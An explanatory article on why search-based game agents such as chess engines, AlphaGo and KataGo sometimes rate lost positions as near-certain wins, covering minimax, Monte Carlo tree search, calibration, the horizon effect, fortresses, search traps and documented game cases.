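# Confident misjudgment in search-based agents and how it is detected

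## How does a search-based agent judge a position, and when is it confidently wrong?

A search-based agent is a program that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best. A position is the state of a game or task when the agent must choose. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s. The best-known recent examples are AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. KataGo is an open-source Go program that many players use to analyse their games. Agents this strong have still rated lost positions as nearly certain wins and played on accordingly.

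### Minimax and the evaluation function

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each move by one player adds one layer, or ply. If the tree is small enough to write out in full, a procedure by the name of minimax finds the best move. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, works through a tree of two plies. The agent has three moves (call them A, B and C), the opponent has three replies to each, and the nine resulting positions have these values for the agent:

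- after A: 6, 1, 2
- after B: 3, 4, 2
- after C: 1, 6, 5

The opponent wants the agent to do badly, so it picks the smallest number in each row, which makes the three moves worth 1, 2 and 1. The agent picks the largest of these, so it plays B and the root is worth 2. The two 6s don't affect the result, because a competent opponent never allows them.

No program can run minimax to the end of a real game. Chess has something like 10^47 positions, and at a nanosecond each, going through them all would take about 10^20 times the age of the universe. Alpha-beta pruning, a refinement of minimax that skips branches which cannot change the answer, can at best reduce a million end positions to about a thousand, but the tree still soon becomes too large to search as depth increases. So the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching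 further from it. In the classic chess programs this is a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Plaat describes these scores as crude approximations in almost all games, and points out that minimax does nothing to smooth their errors. Taking a maximum selects the highest score, even when that score is high by mistake.

### One iteration of Monte Carlo tree search

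Nobody found a good hand-written evaluation function for Go, and its game tree is far larger than that of chess. The method that worked was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. It grows its tree one position at a time and mostly explores moves that look promising. In AlphaZero and its relatives, a policy network and a value network guide the search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, called the move's prior. The value network predicts the final result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When both are parts of one larger network, programmers call them the policy head and the value head. Each iteration of the search has four steps.

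**Selection.** The search starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the largest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Q is the average value of all the positions the search has evaluated so far beneath the move, from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. P is the move's prior. N is the number of visits to the position where the move is chosen, meaning how many times the search has passed through it, and n is the number of visits to the move itself. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses 1.1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) still uses the rule in the same form.

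An invented example with N = 100 and c = 1.1 shows the two terms at work:

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.095 | 0.695 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.160 | 0.710 |
| Z | −0.20 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.055 | −0.145 |

The search goes down Y. X has the better average, but X has already had four times the attention.

When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position, a step called expansion. An unvisited move has no average value to use as Q, so the program needs a substitute. KataGo uses the parent position's value minus up to 0.2.

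Early MCTS programs evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game and recording who won. AlphaZero-style agents use a neural network instead. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes, the network takes the new position and outputs a value for it and priors for the moves that lead out of it.

During **backup**, the search passes the new value back along the path to the root. Each position on the path gains one visit and includes the value in its average. If the new position beneath Y has a disastrous score of −0.90, Y's average falls from 0.55 to (19 × 0.55 − 0.90)/20, or about 0.48.

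That is a mild reaction. If the disaster comes from the opponent's best reply, minimax would lower Y's value to −0.90 at once. MCTS lowers it gradually, as the selection rule, which favours the opponent on the opponent's turns, sends more and more visits to the damaging reply. For UCT, an older selection rule without priors, the average has been proven to converge to the minimax value eventually, though this can take a very long time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, counts the averaging as an advantage because a neural network's occasional errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta carries the biggest one up to the root. This argument holds for errors that point in different directions, but if the network overrates every position in the subtree, the average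 will be too high as well.

When the search budget runs out, the agent uses visit counts to choose its move. In test matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, which allows 800 iterations per move, it picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visits. Visit counts are more reliable than the average evaluation because a high average may come from only a few evaluations.

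### Where the network gets its judgment

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns from self-play: the agent plays both sides of a game, using MCTS for every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and once the game is over it adds the final result, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following quantity small, where v is the predicted result and **p** the list of priors:

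$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the priors towards the moves the search preferred, so the next search starts from better guesses. The last term only keeps the weights from growing large. AlphaZero trained this way on 21 million games of Go.

The value network is harder to train than the policy network because every move of a game yields a new target for the policy, but the value gets, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes the same problem and adds that the scarcity can slow down the improvement of the whole agent. KataGo addresses this partly by playing more games, searching quickly on three turns out of four, and partly by having the network also predict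 the final score and the owner of each point on the board. If one misjudged corner decided a game, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership target does.

The value estimates how the game would end if the agent went on playing against itself. This estimate is close to the correct result as long as one of the two sides finds the right moves. When both sides overlook the same capture, the wrong player wins, z records that result, and training reinforces the mistake. Positions that never come up in self-play contribute nothing to training.

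### Confident misjudgment

A search-based agent makes a confident misjudgment when it wrongly evaluates a position as a near-certain win or loss and acts on that evaluation.

In a game like Go, nothing is hidden and a half point in the scoring rules out draws, so one side can always win with best play. An agent that gives itself a 99% chance of winning is therefore wrong if the opponent has a line of play that beats every defence. Losing a single game does not prove that the evaluation was wrong, because the agent may have blundered later, and a 99% forecast should fail one time in a hundred anyway. A false value in a side branch does no harm if it never affects the choice of move. But evaluations can also determine when an agent resigns. AlphaZero resigned in its test matches when its estimated winning chance fell to 5%, so a false "certain loss" could have made it resign a winning position.

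An estimated 99% chance of winning can itself be uncertain. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put heads at 50%, but the first has far more evidence. A typical agent reports its estimate without showing how much evidence supports it. The network of Silver and colleagues outputs move probabilities and a single number for the expected result (0.98 on their scale corresponds to a 99% chance of winning if there are no draws). It doesn't output a margin of error, and nothing in the training formula would teach it to. It can return 0.98 both for a position that resembles thousands in its training and for one that resembles none.

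The exploration term measures only the uncertainty that comes from having examined a move few times, so visit counts can't supply the missing margin. Plaat describes the term's counterpart in UCT as a measure of the uncertainty of a move's value. But ten thousand visits to one move shrink the term to almost nothing, even if the network has misjudged all ten thousand positions.

### Calibration, and what an average can hide

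The usual test of an agent's stated probabilities is whether they are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent goes on to win 99% of the positions it gave a 99% chance of winning, 80% of those it gave 80%, and so on.

Suppose an agent has rated 10,000 positions at 99%, and 50 of them contain an unusual arrangement of stones that the network evaluates incorrectly.

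| Positions rated 99% | Number | Won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the arrangement | 9,950 | 9,900 | 99.5% |
| With the arrangement | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration overall because the agent's slight underconfidence about ordinary positions exactly offsets its errors on the unusual ones, which it misjudges every time. A class of positions that the value network systematically misjudges in this way is called a blind spot. A calibration test over all positions will not reveal it unless someone counts that class separately.

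So calibration always belongs to a particular mix of positions. Change the mix and the figure changes, with no change in the agent. An opponent who knows how to bring about the arrangement can make it appear in every game, and then the row that matters is the one with 0%. Something close to this has happened to KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, compared the error of its predictions in self-play with the error in games that it lost to an opponent trained to beat it, and found the error far higher through most of the lost games. (They measured prediction loss, a penalty for putting probability on the wrong result, which is related to calibration but not the same thing.)

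### Three places where the error can enter

Plaat's small tree shows how a bad move can look good. Move C is worth 1 because the opponent's best reply leaves the agent with 1, while the other two replies leave it with 6 and 5. The agent could mistakenly value C at 5 in three ways.

The search may stop too early. If it ends after one ply, before reaching the opponent's reply, the evaluation function has to score the position after C directly. It might give 5 based on visible features such as material.

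The search may miss the moves that matter. If it goes two plies deep but examines only the replies worth 6 and 5, it values the position at 5, whatever the other replies are worth. Plain minimax avoids this error because it examines every move, but MCTS neglects most moves by design. AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol is the best-known suspected case.

The evaluation may also be wrong. Suppose the search examines all three replies, but the evaluation function scores the dangerous one 7 instead of 1. The minimum of 7, 6 and 5 is again 5. In the games reported by Wang and colleagues, KataGo lost because of a weakness of this kind in its network, after putting its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game.

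In all three cases, the agent chooses C at an estimated value of 5 but gets 1, when B would have secured 2. The value at the root is also the same, so it can't be used to identify the fault, and each fault needs a different fix. A deeper search addresses the early stop, and a wider search addresses the missing reply. If the evaluation is wrong, more search helps only if it gets past the misjudged position to others that the function scores correctly. In an AlphaZero-style agent, the faults may well occur together because one network outputs both policy and value. An error in how the network processes a pattern could produce both a false value and a low prior for the move that would expose the false value.

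### The rules of Go that the cases depend on

Most of the documented cases come from Go, in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group; diagonal contact does not count (British Go Association, *American Go Association Rules*). The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. Stones otherwise stay where they were placed, and no player may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

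A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played in one has no liberties, while the other keeps the group on the board. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. KataGo's published rules also define a stricter category, pass-alive groups, which the opponent cannot capture even by playing any number of moves in a row.

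A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the area scoring rules on John Tromp's page *The game of Go*, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for every empty point that only their stones enclose. White also receives komi, a fixed compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp's basic rules have no such step, so every stone still on the board counts. The variant that KataGo used in self-play makes an exception only for stones inside territory surrounded by pass-alive groups. Everywhere else, a player who wants credit for a dead group has to capture it before the game ends.

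Area scoring also means that a single group can decide the game. If Black captures 40 white stones and keeps the space, White loses 40 points and Black gains 40, a swing of 80 points. By comparison, a komi of 7.5 points is enough to balance the advantage of moving first. A value network that misjudges those stones as alive can therefore predict the wrong winner even if it evaluates the rest of the board correctly.

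## What does a search of limited depth fail to see?

A search that stops at a fixed depth misses whatever happens beyond it. It can also favor moves that delay a coming loss past the depth limit, where the loss no longer affects the score. Chess programmers of the 1960s saw their programs sometimes give away one piece after another for nothing, an error too consistent to be explained by missing information alone.

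Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973), he traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that ends the search. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives a fuller account. For such a program, he wrote, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". In his simplest example, a one-ply search has White's queen take a rook because the capture makes the material level and the search stops before the reply that wins the queen.

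### A bishop that cannot be saved

Berliner's main example is a position in which White is bound to lose a bishop. Friedel (2020) retells it in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article. A black pawn on b5 attacks the bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by moving a pawn from c5 to c4. White also has a pawn on e4 and a rook on the d-file. Black also has a pawn on d6, a knight on f6 and a bishop on d7.

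The program searches three plies, then follows any captures before it scores the position. The illustrative piece values below are 1 for a pawn, 3.5 for a bishop or knight and 5 for a rook, and the starting balance is 0.

If White retreats at once with Bb3, Black plays c4, and the bishop can take a pawn before it is captured. White loses a bishop worth 3.5 and gains a pawn worth 1, for a score of −2.5. That is the true value of the position, and the program searches for a line that loses less.

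The program finds the pawn move e5, which attacks the knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the trade is even, so Black does better to capture the pawn with dxe5. White plays Bb3 on the third ply, where the search reaches its limit. No capture wins the bishop on b3, so the score is −1 for the lost pawn, and the program plays e5.

Black takes the pawn, and the bishop is in as much danger as before. Retreating now would bring the total to −3.5. But Black's capture has opened the d-file, so the program finds Rxd7 Nxd7, which trades a rook for a bishop, followed by Bb3 on the third ply. This line totals −2.5, so the program gives up the rook.

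| White's turn | Line behind the chosen move | Program's score | Score once the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e5 dxe5, Bb3 | −1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | Rxd7 Nxd7, Bb3 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 3 | Bb3 c4, any move | −5 | −5 |

On the third turn, White has nothing left to sacrifice, and the score is finally accurate. White has lost twice as much as it would have by giving up the bishop at the start. The first two scores were both too high by 2.5, the value of the loss that lay beyond the search depth. Had White begun five pawns ahead, the program would have reported +4, then +2.5, then 0. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

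So the errors are not random. In a position like this one, the highest scores belong to the lines that hide the loss.

### Gains taken too early

Berliner called the delaying moves the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes an advantage immediately because it can't search deeply enough to see that waiting would bring a better version of it.

One of his positions has White with a pawn about to promote. A program searching three plies advances it immediately. Black can then give up a knight for the pawn, leaving White to checkmate the bare king with a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously awkward. White could instead have spent two moves bringing the bishop to d4. Black can't prevent this, and afterwards the pawn becomes a queen that Black can't trade the knight for. The program's move does win material, so its score isn't badly wrong, but it leaves White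 with a hard win instead of an easy one.

In another position, searched to five plies, White wants a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move. The program chooses a line that exchanges pawns and then rooks, which takes four plies, and puts the knight on e5 with the fifth. The search stops there, before Black's pawn move, so the program scores the position with the knight still on e5. On the next turn its search reaches the pawn move, but the program has already exchanged pawns for nothing.

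This second example blurs Berliner's distinction, because his definition of the negative form includes making an unachievable result look achievable, which is what happens with the knight. It may be more useful to divide the cases by what fixes them. A deeper search exposes the knight manoeuvre, but Berliner doubted that depth was the answer for the promoting pawn, and said that missing the right plan was excusable even in a five-ply search. In that case, the program needs a rule that a gain the opponent can't take away will still be available later.

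### What the remedies catch

Programs of the early 1970s already had the standard remedy, quiescence search. At the depth limit, the program keeps searching captures until the position is quiet, and only then applies the evaluation function. This catches cases where a queen takes a rook and is then recaptured, but it misses the trapped bishop because the move that wins it, c4, captures nothing. A programmer can add quiet attacking moves to the quiescence search, but it will still omit some other kind of move. If it included every move, it would be the main search again, with no depth limit to stop it.

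Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program and the one from Northwestern University went a step further by searching two plies past the end of each new best line, to check whether the reason for preferring it held up. In the bishop position that is enough, because c4 appears right away and sacrificing the e-pawn no longer looks good. But two extra plies reveal only one-move threats. Berliner pointed out that two-move threats still go undetected, and that programmers seldom noticed because their programs lost most games for cruder reasons.

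Extensions apply the same idea throughout the tree by searching some moves more deeply than others. Chessprogramming Wiki, an online reference for chess programmers, lists check extensions among the main measures against the horizon effect. A check leaves few legal replies, so searching past it takes little computation. In a common version, a check and its reply together count as one ply toward the depth limit instead of two.

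Berliner's thesis contains a good test for depth-limited search, a position in which White sacrifices the queen and mates on the tenth move, the 19th ply. The first eight moves are checks, and the ninth is a quiet pawn move, after which White mates whatever Black replies. With check extensions, the first sixteen plies count as eight, so the program needs a depth allowance of eleven plies instead of nineteen, but the best programs of 1974 searched only about five. The quiet ninth move also gets no extension. If the allowance runs out there, the program evaluates a position in which it has sacrificed its queen and found no mate.

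Singular extensions, which the Carnegie Mellon chess machine Deep Thought made well known in the late 1980s, search a move more deeply when it scores much better than every alternative, on the grounds that the player has no real choice. They don't depend on checks, so they can find forced sequences of quiet moves. They don't help when the defender has several equally hopeless replies, because none scores much better than the others. The program also has to search the alternatives before it can tell that a move is singular, so it still misses a decisive move just past the depth limit.

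Iterative deepening means searching to one ply, then starting again to two, then three, until time runs out. Programmers use it mostly to manage the clock and to decide which moves to examine first, but it also produces a series of scores. In the bishop position, a three-ply search gives −1. A five-ply search scores the line with both sacrifices at −2.5, the same as giving up the bishop immediately, so the delay no longer gains anything. The fall from −1 to −2.5 is a sign that the three-ply search missed something. A loss beyond the deepest search causes no such fall, so the scores stay steady and seem to confirm a wrong evaluation.

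These numbers also show why depth helps in practice. With every two extra plies of search, the program needs one more sacrifice to keep the loss hidden, and eventually the sacrifices add up to more material than the loss itself. This can take many plies when the threatened piece is worth much more than each sacrifice. Friedel describes an ending that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Programs of 1983 tended instead to sacrifice four pawns to White's bishop, one after another, which lost a rook's worth of pawns and turned the win into a draw.

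Searching deeper requires much more computation. Brudno (2000) calculates in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* that, with 20 legal moves in each position, a search reaches 8,000 end positions at three plies, 3.2 million at five and 1.28 billion at seven. With plain minimax, a computer 400 times faster can search only two plies deeper.

Berliner concluded that programs of this type could never reach master strength, and that shifting the horizon would not solve the problem. His own program, CAPS-II, dropped the fixed depth limit and followed only moves with a stated purpose. It regularly looked ten plies ahead and solved some deep combinations. However, it failed some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it did not play good chess.

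His prediction turned out to be wrong, although the effect he described was real. In *A Short History of Computer Chess*, Marsland (1990) regards the playoff for the 1980 world computer championship, which the program Belle won convincingly, as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge. By 1990, machines sold in ordinary shops played at master level. But more depth doesn't improve every decision, and in some game trees it leads to worse moves. Marsland still listed the horizon effect as an "unresolved defect" in 1992. On modern hardware, programs no longer make the mistake in the old examples. When Friedel republished his article in 2020, he tried to let readers experience the mistake with the four pawns, but an engine running in a web browser won the ending every time, even with a thousandth of a second per move.

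### Fortresses

A search misjudges some positions at any practical depth. One example is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break, however much extra material it has. The evaluation function counts the extra material as an advantage, but the stronger side cannot use it to win.

Berliner illustrates the problem with two king-and-pawn endings. In the first, White is a pawn ahead and wins easily by walking the king round the edge of the board, through a3, to attack Black's pawns from behind. Programs of his day missed this plan. They moved the king to the centre, where it scored best, and then had to move it away on their next turn. The second ending adds a white pawn on b4 and a black pawn on b5. White is still one pawn ahead, so a count of material gives both positions the same score, but the new pawns block the king's route and the game is a draw.

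In a fortress, a longer search mostly finds the same material on different squares. The game is a draw if both sides make fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that can be a hundred plies away, and the side that is ahead can restart the count by pushing a pawn. Like the sacrifices in the bishop example, the pawn push moves an unwelcome result, here a draw, back beyond the search's depth.

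Engines still had this problem in 2020. Friedel mentioned positions that were "fairly simple for humans but extremely difficult for chess engines", and a reader of his article replied with one. White gives up a rook and a pawn, then offers a bishop that Black can't take without stalemate. If Black declines, the white bishop shuttles back and forth and holds off the remaining pawns. The reader reported that engines avoid the stalemate because of Black's huge material advantage, and that most fail to detect, even many moves later, that Black cannot win. This is one person's report and gives no engine scores, but the behaviour is what the mechanism predicts.

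A score that stays the same as the search deepens is a warning sign, since a winning advantage should eventually lead to a capture, a new queen or mate, but slow wins can also leave the score unchanged for a long time. Brudno gives a position that White wins trivially with a ten-move manoeuvre, which a simple fixed-depth search doesn't find. Until the search is deep enough to reach the end of the manoeuvre, the scores don't distinguish that position from a fortress.

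Endings with few pieces can be solved exactly by a method Brudno calls backward enumeration. The program starts from every position in which one side is checkmated, works out which positions lead there by force in one ply, then in two, and so on. Any position it never reaches is not a win. The method can therefore determine whether a fortress holds without an evaluation function, but the number of positions grows so fast with each added piece that it can't cover the middle of a game.

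A player who acts on a false advantage can lose a game that would otherwise be drawn. At Gibraltar in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had built a fortress that his opponent Bu's queen could not break alone. Bu brought his king through a7, c8 and d8 to help, made no progress, and then moved it to a square where Nakamura checkmated him. Bu was human, but a program that scores a fortress as winning may also avoid a draw and try something else.

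### How people played against the horizon

Human players learned to exploit these weaknesses. They aimed for advantages that would appear only beyond the program's search depth, such as a pawn that would decide the endgame twenty moves later. Short-term traps were useless because the program calculated them faster than the players did. They kept the position closed and the pieces on the board, since every exchange leaves fewer moves to consider and lets the program search deeper. Many also chose unusual openings to get the program out of its opening book, the store of prepared moves that it plays without searching.

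Friedel shows how precisely a person could exploit a known depth limit. In a test position from 1983, White can capture a stranded black knight but then loses, because Black's king comes forward and the pawns win. Playing the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, at one of its lower levels, he left the knight alone and made a pointless king move. The winning king advance would now lose the knight within the computer's search depth, so the computer gave up a pawn to delay the capture, and later a second pawn. White then took the knight, which left a drawn game. The same king move would have lost against a sensible human.

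Anti-computer play eventually stopped working. Marsland and his co-editor Jonathan Schaeffer recount that David Levy, an international master, had spent twenty years challenging programmers to beat him when he lost all four games of a match to Deep Thought in December 1989. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second. The plan backfired, and Kasparov wrote afterwards that in playing anti-computer chess he had also been playing against his own style. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz, and as late as 2008 Nakamura beat the program Rybka with anti-computer play in a three-minute game.

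### The rook sacrifice in Toronto

In the first round of the second World Computer Chess Championship, in Toronto on 7 August 1977, spectators may not have looked far enough ahead to see why a program gave away a piece. Such a move looks like a result of the horizon effect when no reason for it is visible.

Kaissa, the Soviet program that held the title, was playing Black against Duchess, from Duke University. On move 34 Duchess gave check with its queen from a8. The natural reply was to move the king to g7. Kaissa instead moved its rook to e8, where the queen took it for nothing, and Kaissa resigned fourteen moves later. According to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977), Kaissa lost because the Soviet team had reprogrammed it a few weeks earlier and overlooked a bug. Since then, the usual explanation has been that the rook move was the best defence against a mate that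 the experts in the hall had missed.

The full game score in Chessprogramming Wiki's *WCCC 1977* shows that the mate was there. Black has four legal replies to the check. If the king goes to g7, White checks again by moving the queen to f8, and the king has to take it. White then checks with the bishop from h6 and the rook from c8. Black can only block with the queen and the other rook, and White mates by move 39. Two of the other replies block the check with the queen and lose it, while the fourth, a rook move, loses only a rook.

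It also stops the mate. Black's rook on e7 was blocking Black's queen on d6 from guarding f8. Giving the rook away clears the line, so White can no longer sacrifice its own queen on f8.

The line after the king move runs to ten plies, but every White move in it is a check, so a program with check extensions could reach the mate with a nominal search depth of about six plies. We can't tell from the record of the game whether Kaissa calculated it this way. A bug may also have damaged its play earlier in the game, in which case the magazine was partly right. But the rook move was correct and can be explained without a bug.

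The Toronto sacrifice looks much like the rook sacrifice in Berliner's example. Only playing out the alternatives shows the difference. In Berliner's example, the bishop is lost whether or not White gives up the rook, whereas the Toronto sacrifice removed the threatened mate for good. An alarm that reacts to strange-looking moves, or to the surprise of strong players, would report both sacrifices as errors, even though the one in Toronto was the best move available.

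## How can a selective search give too little attention to the decisive move?

Monte Carlo tree search may follow a promising line for twenty plies while giving most other moves few or no visits. If the neglected moves include the opponent's best reply, the agent may play into a loss that a much cruder program would have found with a four-ply search.

### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied this weakness in chess. They say a player falls into a level-k search trap when their move lets the opponent force a win in k plies. In a level-1 trap, the opponent wins immediately. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, and then wins on the next turn however the player replies. The levels are odd because the opponent makes both the first and the last move. Minimax finds the trap by searching k + 1 plies, including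 the move into it.

Such traps were common. The researchers took 200 grandmaster games and another 200 in which a program played about one move in three at random and chose the rest sensibly. They stopped each game at several points and checked whether the player to move could fall into a shallow trap. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of the grandmaster games contained one, as did up to 15% of the partly random games. These figures count chances to blunder, including those that the grandmasters saw and avoided.

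Averaging hides these losses. Suppose that both sides always have 30 legal moves, that only one of the opponent's moves wins at each turn, and that all other lines average out to 0. If the search starts by spreading its visits evenly, one visit in 30 returns −1 in a level-1 trap, so the average is about −0.03. At level 3 the opponent needs two winning moves, so only one line in 900 ends in the loss. At level 5 it is one in 27,000. Minimax returns −1 in all three cases. MCTS would eventually converge to −1 too, but at level 5 the opponent's winning first move has almost the same average as the other 29, which gives the search little basis for favoring it.

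Ramanujan and colleagues measured the effect with UCT, the selection rule without priors. They let it examine as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. Each row below comes from one chess position, and the true value of every trap move is −1.

| Trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
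| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At level 7, the best move and the trap move, which leads to a forced loss, differ by 0.007. UCT still ranks the trap move lower, but with differences this small it could easily choose a bad move somewhere in a long game.

One possible reason is that UCT had hardly visited the trap. To test this, the researchers started the search inside it, so every iteration had to pass through it, and let UCT examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon scored the level-3 trap as lost. Its values for the level-5 and level-7 traps mostly stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 win. In the level-5 trap, nearly 70% of the iterations went deeper than five plies, past the point where the game should have been over.

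Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps very unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board, and suggested that this helps to explain why UCT did so well in Go and so badly in chess. Their UCT had no neural network to guide it. AlphaZero later beat the strongest chess programs with a search that averages in the same way, so a well-trained network must help it avoid most traps. The network can do this by giving the refutation a high prior, but if it gives the refutation a very low prior, the search may explore that move too little to notice the trap.

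### How long a move can go without a visit

The selection rule, which takes the move with the largest Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n), shows how long the search can ignore such a move. Suppose one favourite has received nearly all the visits, and the program gives an unvisited move a default value 0.10 below the favourite's. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is a difference of five percentage points in winning chance. The unvisited move has n = 0, so the search first tries it when c·P·√N exceeds 0.10. With c = 1.5 and a prior of 0.0001, this requires

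$$N > \left(\frac{0.10}{1.5 \times 0.0001}\right)^2 \approx 444{,}000$$

The number of visits a position needs before the search first tries a move is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that move's prior. A move with a prior of 1% gets its first visit after about 44 visits to the position, and one with a prior of 0.1% after about 4,400.

A single visit may not be enough. If the network's evaluation after the move is also 0.10 below the favourite's, the move gets its second visit after about 1.8 million visits and its tenth after about 44 million. If the network's first evaluation reflects the move's strength, the search will return to it much sooner. The search risks neglecting moves that look ordinary until a few plies later.

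The calculation ignores the favourite's own exploration term, which would raise the first figure to about 464,000 if the favourite held almost the entire prior. It also assumes that all the values stay fixed. If the search finds a problem with the favourite and lowers its value by 0.10, the neglected move may get a visit almost immediately. Some programs also increase c as visits accumulate, which makes the first visit come sooner. For a move at the root, N counts every visit in the search, but for a reply deeper in the tree, it counts only the visits that reach the position where that reply is available.

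In the mailing-list discussion *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017), Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, said that moves with a prior below about 0.1% don't get searched in practice. He still regularly saw positions where one of these was the winning move.

Pascutto gave an example from late in a game. White could win at once with a sequence starting at the point O16, but Leela's policy network gave 94.46% to another move, G11, and a combined 0.03% to all moves outside its top three. O16 ranked fourth, so its prior was at most 0.0003. With the constants used above, the search would have to visit the position at least 49,000 times before trying O16. Pascutto had White play G11 and then asked Leela to move for Black, who could now win by half a point at O16. Leela's network put 99.9% on a different move, and the program resigned.

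This confident misjudgment is a false certainty of losing, which people notice less often than a false certainty of winning. Leela had the O16 sequence in some of its other variations, so the network didn't miss it entirely, but it gave the move too little weight in the position where it mattered.

To keep the search from neglecting unlikely moves, Pascutto had tried giving every move a minimum prior in Go. This was unsuccessful because every visit to an unlikely move is one fewer for the likely ones. Selectivity is usually worth the risk. Hiroshi Yamashita described a program, HiraBot, that considered only its network's top eight moves at the root and the top four everywhere else. Searching six plies this way, it won 520 of 540 games against the same policy network playing without search. The moves it ignored rarely mattered, but the search would miss a decisive move that it had excluded.

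### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had already won the match when the fourth game began on 13 March 2016. It played Black. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), writes in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that it held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78, Lee placed a white stone at L11, among black stones near the middle of the board. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so and replied at K10. It resigned after 180 moves.

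Demis Hassabis explained AlphaGo's loss on Twitter during the game. He first wrote that AlphaGo had become confused at move 87, as Inverse reported, then corrected himself, saying that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo had not detected it until move 87. NPR (2016) quoted his clarification that he meant the value network's output, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". The evaluation therefore took eight plies to reflect the danger. Hassabis also said that the team was not yet sure what had happened.

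Game four is a weaker case than KataGo's losses at above 99%, because AlphaGo's estimate was only 70%. That estimate may even have been about right when AlphaGo had to choose its reply. Kim Myungwan, a professional of the highest rank, concluded that the wedge fails if Black answers at L10, according to a post in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move”* (2018). The amateur player Solomon also thought L10 stronger than K10 in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread from March 2016. L10 was not easy to find, and another contributor noted that the professional An Younggil had missed it while watching the game.

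Later programs also favour Black. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (January 2020) reported that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78, but it gave no figures.

*Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* describes a longer experiment that an amateur ran with Leela Zero, an open-source program built on DeepMind's published methods. Before the wedge at L11, Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning. It never examined L11 in 5 million playouts for White. If its constants were similar to those in the calculation above, its prior for that move was below about 0.00003. When the experimenter placed the stone there, Leela Zero chose the same replies for Black as AlphaGo had until move 83, where it chose L14 instead of N8. When it played both sides from there, White did not win.

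One continuation by one fairly small network isn't enough to establish who was winning. But if it is right, K10 had not yet lost the game, and AlphaGo lost it with its later moves. Leela Zero's neglect of L11 would also have done White no harm, since the move didn't work against good play.

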